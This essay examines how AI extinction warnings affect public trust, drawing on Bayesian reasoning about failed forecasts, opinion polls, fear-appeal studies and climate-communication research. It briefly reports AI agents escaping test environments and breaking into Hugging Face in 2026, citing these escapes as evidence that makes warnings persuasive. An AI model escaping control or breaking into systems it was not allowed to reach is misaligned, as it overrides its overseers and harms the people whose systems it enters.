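Suppose a warner puts the risk of extinction at 10% over ten years, a sceptic puts it at zero, and a listener gives each a 50% chance of being right. If the risk is constant over the decade, the warner's view implies about a 97% chance of no extinction in the first three years (0.9 to the power of 0.3), while the sceptic's implies 100%. After three years without extinction, the listener's confidence in the warner should fall from 50% to 0.97 ÷ (0.97 + 1), or about 49%.

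Three years without extinction have therefore lowered the listener's confidence in the warner by one percentage point. This is close to Hubinger's position. Even if all ten years pass without extinction, that confidence should fall only to 47%.

Now suppose a forecaster gave some event a 90% chance of happening by a certain date, a sceptic gave it 10%, and the date passes without it. The forecaster had given this outcome a 10% chance and the sceptic 90%, so a listener who began undecided between them should now give the forecaster's view a probability of 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9), or 10%. The forecaster loses far more credibility from one missed date than the cautious warner did from a decade in which nothing happened.

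The table shows the same calculation for three estimates of the risk over ten years, each compared with a sceptic's estimate of zero. The listener starts at 50% every time.

| Warner's estimate for ten years | Confidence in the warner after three quiet years | After ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 47% |
| 50% | 45% | 33% |
| 90% | 33% | 9% |

A researcher who gives the same estimate in fifty interviews has made one forecast, so a year without a catastrophe counts against it only once. Listeners may well count fifty false alarms, but that would misread the evidence. It is reasonable, however, to lose faith in someone who was 90% sure and wrong.

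Assuming constant risk also favours the sceptic. Most people who issue extinction warnings think the danger grows as AI becomes more capable, and Amodei has said that the models of 2023 were too weak for a pause to have taught anyone much. On that view, the early years were likely to be quiet, so they are even weaker evidence against the warnings than the table suggests.

A warning that AI "could" kill everyone, without a date or a probability, is almost impossible to refute, because the speaker can always reply that the systems aren't powerful enough yet. That protects the speaker from embarrassment, but it also gives listeners no reason to trust the speaker more as time passes, because the warning is consistent with any outcome.

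If a warning of human extinction came true, nobody would be alive to confirm it. A weather forecaster who raises a false alarm can regain trust by getting a later forecast right. People who predict extinction can't regain trust this way, because living listeners only ever see predictions that have failed or are still pending. People would therefore see a long list of failed doomsday predictions whether the predictions had been silly or sensible. Some philosophers go further and argue that survivors can learn nothing from having survived, since they couldn't have observed anything else. In the calculation above, each quiet year still counts as slight evidence for the sceptic.

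If a warner's reasoning is right, smaller events should come before the disaster, and listeners can learn more from those. For instance, if advanced AI tends to escape human control, there should be minor escapes first. The break-outs from test environments in the summer of 2026 were such events, and they made Coxon's warning more believable than it would have been a year earlier. They are still far from showing that an AI could kill everyone.

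### Dated predictions of climate catastrophe

Environmental campaigners and scientists have been predicting catastrophe for longer than AI researchers have, so more of their predicted dates have passed. In *Apocalypse now?* (2021), Rode and Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate-related apocalypse going back to 1970. The dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020. Rode and Fischbeck point out that such forecasts are hard to evaluate because they have no earlier cases to draw on and are "observed only in their failure".

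Forecasts that mentioned uncertainty were less visible online. Scientists mentioned it far more often than other people did, so the forecasts that spread most widely tended to be confident ones from non-scientists. Rode and Fischbeck suggest that the media's preference for non-scientists may be "anti-uncertainty" rather than "anti-science". They compared existing forecasts rather than running an experiment, so the cautious ones may have spread less for other reasons, such as duller writing. But if Rode and Fischbeck are right, the public mostly hears the kind of forecast that loses the most credibility when its date passes.

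Cautious forecasts can also become bolder as they spread. In September 2026, for example, Axios reported Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings as if both were about this decade. If humanity has survived to 2031, many people will probably remember a prediction that AI would kill everyone by 2030. Coxon and Hubinger may lose credibility over that prediction, even though neither of them made it.

This has already happened on a small scale to *AI 2027*, because many readers took its title as a firm prediction. Someone who stopped listening when its forecast dates moved later wouldn't know that they have since moved earlier again. Company heads who have missed their predicted dates for AGI run the same risk, and partly deserve to, because anyone who misjudges how fast AI will improve will also misjudge when it becomes dangerous.

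Rode and Fischbeck also warn that the united front many climate scientists want to present may make a catastrophe seem more serious but makes the scientists less credible. The one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 was a similar united front that obscured wide disagreement among its signatories about how likely extinction is. A reader who later learns of that disagreement might feel misled, even though the signatories had agreed only that the risk deserved attention.

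### When people act on a warning

A warning can also look false because it worked. Emergency planners sometimes call this the preparedness paradox, and the usual example is the year-2000 computer bug. Many older programs stored years as two digits and would have treated 2000 as 1900. Engineers warned that banks, hospitals and power stations might fail, and governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong when the year changed, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

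The lack of serious disruption from the Y2K bug could mean either that the repairs worked or that the danger was small. One way to tell is to look at places that did few repairs. Critics of the spending point out that countries such as Italy prepared late and also had little trouble. Its defenders reply that those countries depended less on old software and benefited from corrections that suppliers elsewhere had already made. More than a quarter of a century later, people still use the bug as an example of both good planning and hysteria.

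The paradox doesn't explain why the misuse that OpenAI feared from GPT-2 failed to appear, since a similar version was already public. It is no defense of the 2023 extinction warnings either, because companies ignored the call for a pause, so the warnings didn't avert any danger there was. The paradox may apply after 2026. If companies do slow down, as Amodei asked, and no disaster follows, his critics will call his warning a false alarm and his supporters will say that it worked. The lack of a disaster won't be evidence for either side.

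### Hearing the same claim again

Repetition could also help the people who issue warnings, because a familiar claim tends to seem truer. In a 1977 experiment, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to judge whether plausible statements were true, in three sessions two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session, and the students' belief in those rose each time, whether the statements were true or false. Their belief in new statements stayed about the same. Many later experiments have confirmed the result.

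Most of those experiments used trivia, which people have little reason to question. A claim that everyone might die attracts more scrutiny, and news stories that repeat it usually include somebody who disputes it. So the effect may be weaker for extinction warnings than for trivia.

If either effect were strong, it should show up in polls. In YouGov's series, Americans' concern about AI ending the human race fell between April 2023 and the end of 2024, which fits a cry-wolf effect, but it then recovered, which a cry-wolf effect alone wouldn't explain. In Britain, King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that the share of adults who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026. That question covers every kind of risk, but the result doesn't suggest that the public has grown tired of hearing about danger. Repetition and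 false alarms could also be moving opinion in opposite directions and roughly cancelling out, which national averages wouldn't show.

A March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll gives a more direct reason to doubt that people regard the statements about AI as false alarms. It asked Americans whether AI was developing faster or more slowly than they had expected, and 51% said faster while only 8% said slower. People who felt that the industry kept announcing things that never arrived would presumably have said slower.

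### Trust in the people who run AI companies

Whatever the cause, few Americans trust the heads of AI companies. A Quinnipiac University poll at the end of September 2026 found that 74% had little or no trust in them, including 45% who had none. Only 3% trusted them a lot. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reports a Pew survey from November in which 33% had confidence in technology leaders to act in the public's interest, the lowest figure for any group in the survey.

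Earlier polls found much the same. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents a survey of 1,048 adults that the polling firm Morning Consult carried out in May. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers whether people trust businesses in general to use AI responsibly. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) describes a CNBC poll in which people aged 18 to 34 judged nine named technology leaders.

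| Poll, all from 2026 | Whom people judged | Share expressing trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ludwig, November | Technology leaders, on acting in the public's interest | 33% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Leaders of AI companies | 24% |
| TechSpot, August, ages 18 to 34 | Sam Altman | 31% |
| TechSpot, August, ages 18 to 34 | Dario Amodei | 24% |
| Laughlin, May | Leaders of American AI companies, as "credible and trustworthy" | 12% |
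| Gallup | Businesses, on using AI responsibly | 27% |

The 12% makes the leaders look worse than the other figures do, partly because of how Morning Consult asked. People read a list of favourable statements about AI companies and marked the ones they agreed with, and only 31% marked even the most popular one. Altman's lead over Amodei is also hard to interpret, because Altman is much better known and people rarely say they trust somebody they haven't heard of.

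British opinion is similar. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, from early October, found that most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five aren't fans of AI firms.

### Have the warnings lowered that trust?

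The trend in trust is more informative than its level, because a low level doesn't show what lowered it. Gallup found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose for two years to 31% in 2025, then slipped to 27% in 2026, still above its level in 2023 and 2024. If people had been losing faith in the industry because the disasters warned of in 2023 never came, trust should have fallen through 2024 and 2025. However, Gallup's question covers businesses of all kinds, most of which have never mentioned extinction.

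Morning Consult's tracking is more relevant because it covers ten AI brands, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Their average net trust (the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it) rose from 6.2 in January 2025 to about 12 that October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Laughlin links the fall to news about layoffs, deepfakes, privacy, and chatbots' effects on mental health. The Statement on Superintelligence also came out in October 2025, so the timing doesn't rule out extinction warnings as a cause. But no head of a frontier AI company signed it, and if it made its signatories look unreliable, it would be odd for that to lower trust in the companies it opposed.

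People's complaints about the companies point the same way. When Morning Consult gave people a list of unfavourable statements, 39% agreed that AI products spread misinformation and 38% that they threaten jobs. A third agreed that the companies "dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks", and only 13% thought the companies were open about the limits and risks of their products. The list didn't include exaggerating the dangers, so we don't know how many would have chosen that. Still, a large group thinks the industry warns too little, the opposite of Jones's complaint.

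If warnings damaged trust, Anthropic should also have lost more of it than its rivals, because it talks about danger more than most of them. Between April 2025 and April 2026, seven of the ten brands lost trust. Anthropic gained 1.4 points, while OpenAI lost 2.2 and xAI lost 5.5. Axios (2026) reported in May that Anthropic came 15th in a ranking of the reputations of 100 highly visible companies. Its warnings had evidently not ruined its reputation, but neither result shows that warnings improve one. Anthropic had also quarrelled publicly with the Trump administration that spring, which may have won it admirers, and 73% of Morning Consult's respondents had no opinion of the company.

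Morning Consult found that net trust in ChatGPT averaged about 10 in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, some 30 points lower than in the other countries it tracked. People in those four countries read most of these warnings in their own language, so the pattern is consistent with warnings eroding trust, but it fits many other explanations equally well. Net trust is about as low in Sweden and the Netherlands as in Britain, and it is above 70 in Nigeria and India, perhaps because people there expect more from new technology.

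All of these comparisons end before September 2026, when the warnings were loudest. Quinnipiac's 74% has no earlier figure for comparison, because its March release reported no question about AI leaders. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans the question directly on 13 November. If YouGov repeats it after the next wave of warnings, the change would be more informative than any single result. Better still, researchers could run an experiment in which they remind half of a group about earlier forecasts that failed, then show everyone the same new warning.

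Averages may also miss the people whose opinions matter most. An official who relied on a forecast and felt misled, as the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan reportedly did over *AI 2027*, can affect policy more than a change of several points in public trust. Officials are also more likely than the public to remember who predicted what.

### Believing the danger without trusting the speaker

Quinnipiac's poll found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and that 74% had little or no trust in the people best known for saying so. The two figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% of Americans must hold both opinions. Distrust of AI companies also exists alongside widespread fear in Britain, where YouGov found in December 2025 that 75% were concerned AI could pose a threat to humanity.

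One explanation is that people often believe an admission from someone they don't trust. If a tobacco executive said that cigarettes cause cancer, few people would doubt it, because the statement hurts the person making it. Many people probably hear extinction warnings the same way. But a listener who accepts the marketing argument, that the warnings help sell AI, has no reason to treat them as admissions, and may then distrust the message as well as the speaker.

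Distrust can even increase the fear, because a dangerous technology is more worrying in the hands of people who seem greedy or careless. In Quinnipiac's poll, more Americans feared what people would do with AI than what autonomous agents would do. Someone who thinks Altman would put profit before safety has an extra reason to worry about what OpenAI is building, whether or not they believe what he says about it.

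The warnings also come from people with much less to gain, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have issued them for years. In 2026, the news also included actual break-ins by AI agents. As repetition makes the idea familiar, people may forget where they first heard it. Belief in the danger can then recover, as it did in America between the end of 2024 and the spring of 2026, even if people still don't trust the heads of the AI companies.

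Low trust probably harms the remedies company heads propose more than it harms their warnings. People who fear AI and distrust its makers have little reason to let those makers decide what counts as safe. Because independent safety standards are so popular, these people will probably be sympathetic to a company head who asks for outside inspection. They will be much harder to persuade to trust a careful company to build superintelligence first, however frightening the warning.

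## What does research on risk communication say about how to warn people?

Frightening messages usually move people's attitudes a little in the intended direction, and they work better when they also tell people something useful they can do. Most extinction warnings don't include this advice. The few tests of warnings about AI were short, and several came from campaigners. They suggest that a real incident can persuade people who don't believe a warning from the head of a company.

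### Dread, unfamiliarity and AI

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts on risk ranked it 20th. The experts mostly went by annual deaths. The League's members knew that nuclear power killed very few people in a normal year, so they must have been judging risk by something other than annual deaths.

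Slovic found that two sets of characteristics explained much of why people fear some dangers more than others. People dread a danger that they can't control and didn't choose, especially if it could kill many people at once or harm future generations. They also fear dangers that are new, invisible and poorly understood by scientists. Extinction by AI has nearly all of these features, so it ought to frighten people far more than familiar dangers such as driving.

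Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, applied Slovic's method to AI with funding from the German Research Foundation. They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Each person rated 15 of 71 scenarios describing things AI might do within ten years. The table gives average ratings for five scenarios, on a scale from −100 (will not happen, or low personal risk) to +100 (will happen, or high personal risk).

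| Within ten years, AI ... | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Risk, experts | Risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | +31 | +42 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 | +44 | +57 |
| destroys many jobs | +57 | +46 | +46 | +49 |
| knows everything about me | +35 | +44 | +74 | +61 |
| supervises our private life | +61 | +56 | +65 | +67 |

Both groups thought that being watched by AI was a bigger personal risk than the destruction of humanity, probably because they considered surveillance much more likely. People had only about ten minutes for the whole survey, so these are quick reactions.

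For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 120 AI researchers and 400 registered American voters to rate how likely AI harms were and, separately, how bad they would be. Both groups rated existential risks as less likely than economic or ethical ones but more damaging. The voters rated AI's risks as both likelier and more damaging than the researchers did. The Transformative Futures Institute, a non-profit that studies such risks, paid for the survey. Only 120 of the 8,000 researchers invited by email took part, so those with strong opinions may be over-represented.

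Superintelligence ranks fairly low among people's worries about AI. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 study of 403 Americans by Clearer Thinking, a website about psychology and decision-making. Superintelligence came 13th of 16 concerns, although the description that people read mentioned "the end of all life on earth". Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control came top. The exact rank of superintelligence means little, because the concerns ranked 4th to 15th had very similar scores.

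In some surveys, AI researchers also mention other dangers more often than extinction. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers "Our survey suggests not", and reports that respondents frequently worried about misuse, though few described a specific case. Grace's surveys asked researchers directly for a probability of extinction or disempowerment and found substantial concern. Both results can be true, because a researcher may give extinction a 5% chance when asked and rarely think about it otherwise.

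Brauner and colleagues also found that members of the public who rated AI as riskier tended to rate it as less useful (a correlation of −0.64). Slovic had found the same pattern with other technologies, and one explanation is that people base both ratings on a general good or bad feeling about the technology. If AI's critics are right that danger makes a product look powerful and therefore worth buying, we might expect the two ratings to rise together. A correlation can't show what a warning would do to either rating, but this one gives advertisers little reason to try selling AI with warnings.

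### How a danger grows or shrinks on its way to the public

Most people learn about technological dangers from scientists, reporters, officials, campaigners and friends, who each decide what to pass on and how alarming to make it. In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Slovic and others called this process the social amplification of risk. The public's reaction can then lead to new laws, lost sales or distrust of a whole industry. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it brought stricter regulation and stronger opposition to nuclear power.

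The same process can make a danger seem smaller. The US government estimates that radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses, causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States. Most people seldom think about it, because there is no one to blame and little to show on television.

Extinction warnings have reached the public through both online video makers and the news. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley, California, where people who normally made videos about romance novels, climate change or technology tips learned how to tell their audiences that rogue AI could wipe out humanity. Campaign groups were recruiting them to do so. In 2023, the pause letter and the extinction statement were widely covered in the news, but *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google searches for "AI extinction"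 stayed extremely low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

Kasperson's theory is less helpful for deciding whether the public is too frightened or not frightened enough. We can count the deaths from radon, so we can say that people underrate it. Nobody has a comparable figure for extinction by AI, so people can disagree about whether public concern is amplification or overdue attention.

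### What fear does to an audience

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change what people do by describing a threat. In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school students talks about tooth decay, some with gruesome pictures and some without. The students who heard the most frightening talk were the most worried, but they changed their dental habits the least. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the defensive reactions that Janis and Feshbach identified: people may stop paying attention, turn on the person who frightened them, or play down the threat.

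In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why fear sometimes works and sometimes produces these reactions. It is among the most widely applied theories of fear appeals, according to *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*, a trial of messages about heavy drinking. A leaflet about radon shows how the model works.

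People who read a warning first judge how serious the threat is (radon causes lung cancer) and whether it applies to them (houses in this town have high levels). If they decide it is trivial or doesn't apply to them, they feel no fear and ignore the warning.

A frightened reader then judges efficacy, which also has two parts. One is whether the recommended action works, and a fan under the floor does remove most of the gas. The other is whether the reader can take that action, and most homeowners can buy a test kit and hire a builder. Readers satisfied on both points try to control the danger, so they order the kit. Those who think that nothing works, or that they could never afford the repair, try to control their fear instead, perhaps by deciding that the government exaggerates or by not thinking about radon again.

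The model therefore predicts that more fear will make people more likely to act if efficacy is high, and more likely to deny the danger if it is low.

### Does fear backfire?

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 papers, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, which is a small effect. The average person who saw the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of people who saw a milder message or none. The effect was about twice as large when the message also included a statement that people could protect themselves. Fear appeals worked better when they were meant to prompt a single action than when they were meant to change a habit for good.

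Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired, even when the messages did not reassure people that they could act effectively against the threat. This conflicts with Witte's model, which predicts that frightening people who feel helpless will do harm. In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), Witte and Mike Allen had instead found that strong fear combined with little such reassurance produced the most defensive responses.

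Critics of fear appeals think the overall average is misleading. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* summarises their argument that fear triggers defensive reactions and is effective only in rare cases. It adds that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work. *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, a review of six meta-analyses, concludes that telling people how to cope matters more than telling them how bad the threat is.

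Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Attitudes are easy to measure and change. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one study recorded whether people got vaccinated. In that study, a flipchart with a fear appeal produced no more tetanus vaccinations than one without. *Going with the Grain of Cognition* adds that defensive reactions may be most common among the people most at risk, which an average across all people can hide.

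Tannenbaum's evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that frightening people generally makes them do the opposite of what you want. The critics have a stronger case when they say that frightening people without giving them advice seldom achieves much. Both sides agree that warnings work better when people believe they can take the recommended action and that it will help.

### What can an ordinary person do about extinction?

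Extinction warnings describe the most severe threat possible, and it applies to every reader. They are weak on efficacy, because the public can't take any step against superintelligence comparable to buying a radon kit. The one-sentence statement of 2023 gave ordinary readers nothing to do. Some warnings reduce efficacy further. Amodei calls stopping AI infeasible, and Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Both may be right, but a frightened reader who believes them can do little except worry or stop listening.

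Most people know how to write to a member of Congress, sign a petition or vote, but they doubt that any of these would work. In focus groups run by the research firm Engagious in the summer of 2026, some liberals expected companies to flout any rules, or the government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men thought that American rules would not restrain China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. In a warning aimed at these men, explaining how such an agreement could be enforced would work better than describing extinction more vividly.

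The problem is smaller for other audiences. A senator can propose a law, an engineer can refuse to work on a project, and a chief executive can delay a model. Fear appeal research therefore suggests that a warning addressed to them would work better than the same warning on the evening news. That research comes mostly from health campaigns, which ask people to change their own behaviour. Telling a pollster that you support a safety law requires much less confidence that you can make a difference.

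### What climate researchers found

Climate change is the closest well-tested comparison, because it is also a global danger that no individual can stop. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 messages and exercises proposed by experts on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each person received one of the 11 or, in the control group, a passage from a literary text. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share a fact about the climate on social media, and effort. They measured effort by letting people do up to eight pages of a tedious number-spotting task and paying for a real tree for each page completed.

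Of the approaches tested, making climate change feel closer in place and time raised belief the most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. Messages designed to cause negative emotions increased information sharing the most, by 12.1%. None of the approaches increased the number of trees people planted, and four reduced it, including the letter and the negative-emotion messages.

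The approaches that reduced planting also took the longest, so some people may have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, five of the 11 approaches increased planting, but some others still reduced it. Average belief was already about 86 out of 100, which left little room for improvement. The effects were largely limited to people who weren't sceptics.

If AI is similar, a frightening post could spread very widely but change few people's behaviour. Campaigners who count views would call Coxon's post a triumph even if it prompted few letters to Congress.

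In climate communication, too, a method's popularity is a poor guide to whether it works. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* found that carbon footprint calculators, which the oil company BP first developed and environmental agencies widely promote, did not change behaviour.

The comparison with climate change has limits. People can see floods and measure temperatures, and they can cut their own emissions slightly, whereas nobody can reduce their personal share of the risk from superintelligence.

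### An hour with an author at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a Harvard book talk by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and answered the audience's questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the survey answers of the 89 people who responded both before and after the event.

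Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this was a move of only one range, because people chose from seven ranges and the middle ones were 20 points wide. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54 of 89) gave the same answer as before, while 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one.

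People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most, with nine of the 15 raising them and none lowering them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The case may be most convincing to people who haven't heard the objections, or the experts may have already taken the arguments into account, but ten experts are too few to tell.

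Soares co-wrote the paper with Kestin, so he was helping to assess his own talk, and his organisation campaigns on the issue. Harvard's Division of Science and library and the Harvard Book Store hosted the event. The study had no comparison group, and nobody asked the audience again a month later. People who have just spent an hour listening to an author may also feel that they ought to agree with him.

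### Other tests of warnings about AI

Shorter messages have had mixed results. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot in which 79% of people said they had become more concerned after spending about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Clearer Thinking asked people the same general questions before and after they read about 16 dangers, and found no increase in concern. Much of the difference probably comes from the method, since people who have just read a warning can easily say that it worried them, even if they would have given the same rating beforehand.

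In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, funded by the American and South Korean governments, articles about catastrophic risks lowered people's opinion of AI in general but hardly changed their views on AI replacing human workers. When the researchers combined their six questions about replacing workers, the evidence favoured no change by about seven to one, which counts against the claim that warnings make AI look more capable. But the questions covered both how capable AI would be and whether people wanted it, so the combined score could miss a change if readers came to think AI more capable but less welcome.

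Trippenbach and colleagues tested which theme would best move people to act. They work for the Seismic Foundation (which campaigns on AI risk), Blue State (a campaign consultancy) and the Centre for Future Generations (a think tank). In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages on six themes, four at a time, and asked which of the four was the most compelling and which the least. Jobs ranked first, with children close behind. Existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

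They explain the result partly by people's avoidance of thoughts of their own death. That explanation is doubtful because a large replication of a classic experiment on reminders of death, run by many laboratories, found no effect. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that people engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives.

A ranking of this kind shows which message people prefer, so the lowest-ranked message might still persuade people and the top one might not lead them to act. Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups give a reason to doubt that a message about jobs would lead to action. Participants cared deeply about losing work to AI but rarely saw it as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

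Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports how groups of liberal and conservative men and women responded to scripts in favour of AI safety rules. They turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part. In late July, they heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

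By the second round, in August, more had come out about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Engagious replaced the three executives with a plain account of the incident, which most participants hadn't heard of. Many were horrified, and dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

Engagious does not name its client or say how many people took part, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, the new version admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made some sceptics more receptive. Still, the result fits the climate finding that people respond to a danger that feels close. Citing an incident also carries a risk for honest communicators, because people can conclude more from it than the evidence supports.

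Whether or not they worried about catastrophe, participants in the first round supported all six policies Engagious described, including safety tests and a switch to turn AI off in a crisis. So campaigners who want these rules may not need to convince people about extinction first. Engagious' most successful script began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moved to the Hugging Face incident and future catastrophe. That order is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction headlines don't reduce concern about present harms.

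None of these AI tests measured whether the effect lasted beyond the session. An advertiser would want to know whether people remembered the message a week later, and a campaigner for new laws needs the effect to last until an election.

### Whom people trust, and what happens when speakers admit an interest

CARMA, a media-analysis company, found that chief executives made up almost half of the people commenting on AI in the coverage it studied, but were among the sources audiences trusted least. Audiences trusted academics most. In a Future of Life Institute survey, one in five people trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. The sources that others trusted included university researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists.

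Academics who warn about AI can't assume that the public will trust them. A study publicised by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in 2025 found that the public viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general.

Speakers who admit a financial interest may mislead their listeners more than if they had said nothing about it. In the best-known experiment on this, by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore in 2005, volunteers guessed how much money was in a jar of coins, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive than when they could keep it secret, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers allowed for some of the bias, but not enough, and their guesses were worse than without the disclosure.

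Later experiments by Sunita Sah and colleagues found that disclosing a conflict of interest often lowers people's trust in an adviser, though it can raise trust when readers take it as a sign of expertise. Researchers don't yet seem to have tested disclosure with extinction warnings. Coxon gave up his chance of owning Anthropic shares and disclosed that he still held shares in OpenAI. The coin experiment suggests that giving up the Anthropic shares did more to protect his listeners than disclosing the OpenAI ones, because an adviser who discloses an interest still has it.

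Some evidence suggests that people believe speakers who make admissions against their own interest. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal was persuasive when he argued for giving prosecutors more power, but not when he argued for giving them less. The conservatives Engagious studied evidently didn't see the company heads' warnings as admissions of this kind. A request for a rule that would plainly cost the company money ought to be more convincing, at least to people who don't suspect regulatory capture.

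### How to state a probability that nobody can calculate

Many experts avoid giving numbers because they fear that uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. When a news story included a range around a figure, such as the number of unemployed, readers' trust fell only slightly. It fell more when the story included a vague statement that the true number could be higher or lower.

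Readers can also misjudge a probability that is given only in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, uses "very likely" to mean a probability above 90%. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that many readers took the phrase to mean a much lower probability. They also found that printing the number next to the words helped, much as stating the probability of frost did in the road-salting experiment.

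These results apply only partly to p(doom), because a range around an unemployment figure comes from a survey with a known margin of error, while Amodei's 10% to 25% is his own judgement.

A warning that gives a probability also needs to state the assumptions behind it. The Harvard survey assumed that companies would carry on unimpeded, which probably led to higher answers than in surveys that leave this open. A clear version of Hubinger's estimate might read: "I think there is more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036. This is my judgement and not a calculation, and many researchers would give a lower figure." This is too long for a headline but would fit in the first paragraph of a news story.

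Mentioning disagreement may help people trust a warning. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) cites earlier research in which people generally trusted messages that gave both sides more than one-sided messages.

### Advice for companies, scientists and journalists

A company that wants the public to take its warnings seriously should rely less on its chief executive's fears and more on what its models have done. It could publish a full account of each serious incident, including the embarrassing parts, and let outside investigators check the account. It should also ask for something specific, such as compulsory safety tests, since the conservatives Engagious studied were more receptive to particular measures than to "more regulation". Sticking to its position when that hurts its own interests may help more than publishing another essay. CARMA concluded that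 Anthropic's safety message resonated only after the company had clashed with the US government over export controls and military AI. CARMA sells advice on reputation, but its conclusion fits the research on people who argue against their own interest.

Independent scientists start with more trust and can lose it by sounding like campaigners. They can state the best objection to their own view, and separate how bad an outcome would be from how likely they think it is. If they speak to the general public, they should say what a voter could usefully support and why it might work. If they don't know of anything that would work, saying so would be more honest than proposing a petition just to have something to offer, and they might do more good by talking to legislators.

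Journalists don't have to get readers to act, so they needn't add hope to a frightening story to make them feel able to. They need to tell readers what a probability covers and that it is a judgement. They should also report what the speaker stands to gain, but disclosing this in the last paragraph won't correct for a biased source, so they need to interview someone without the same interest. If chief executives make up nearly half the voices in coverage of AI, the easiest improvement would be to interview more academics.
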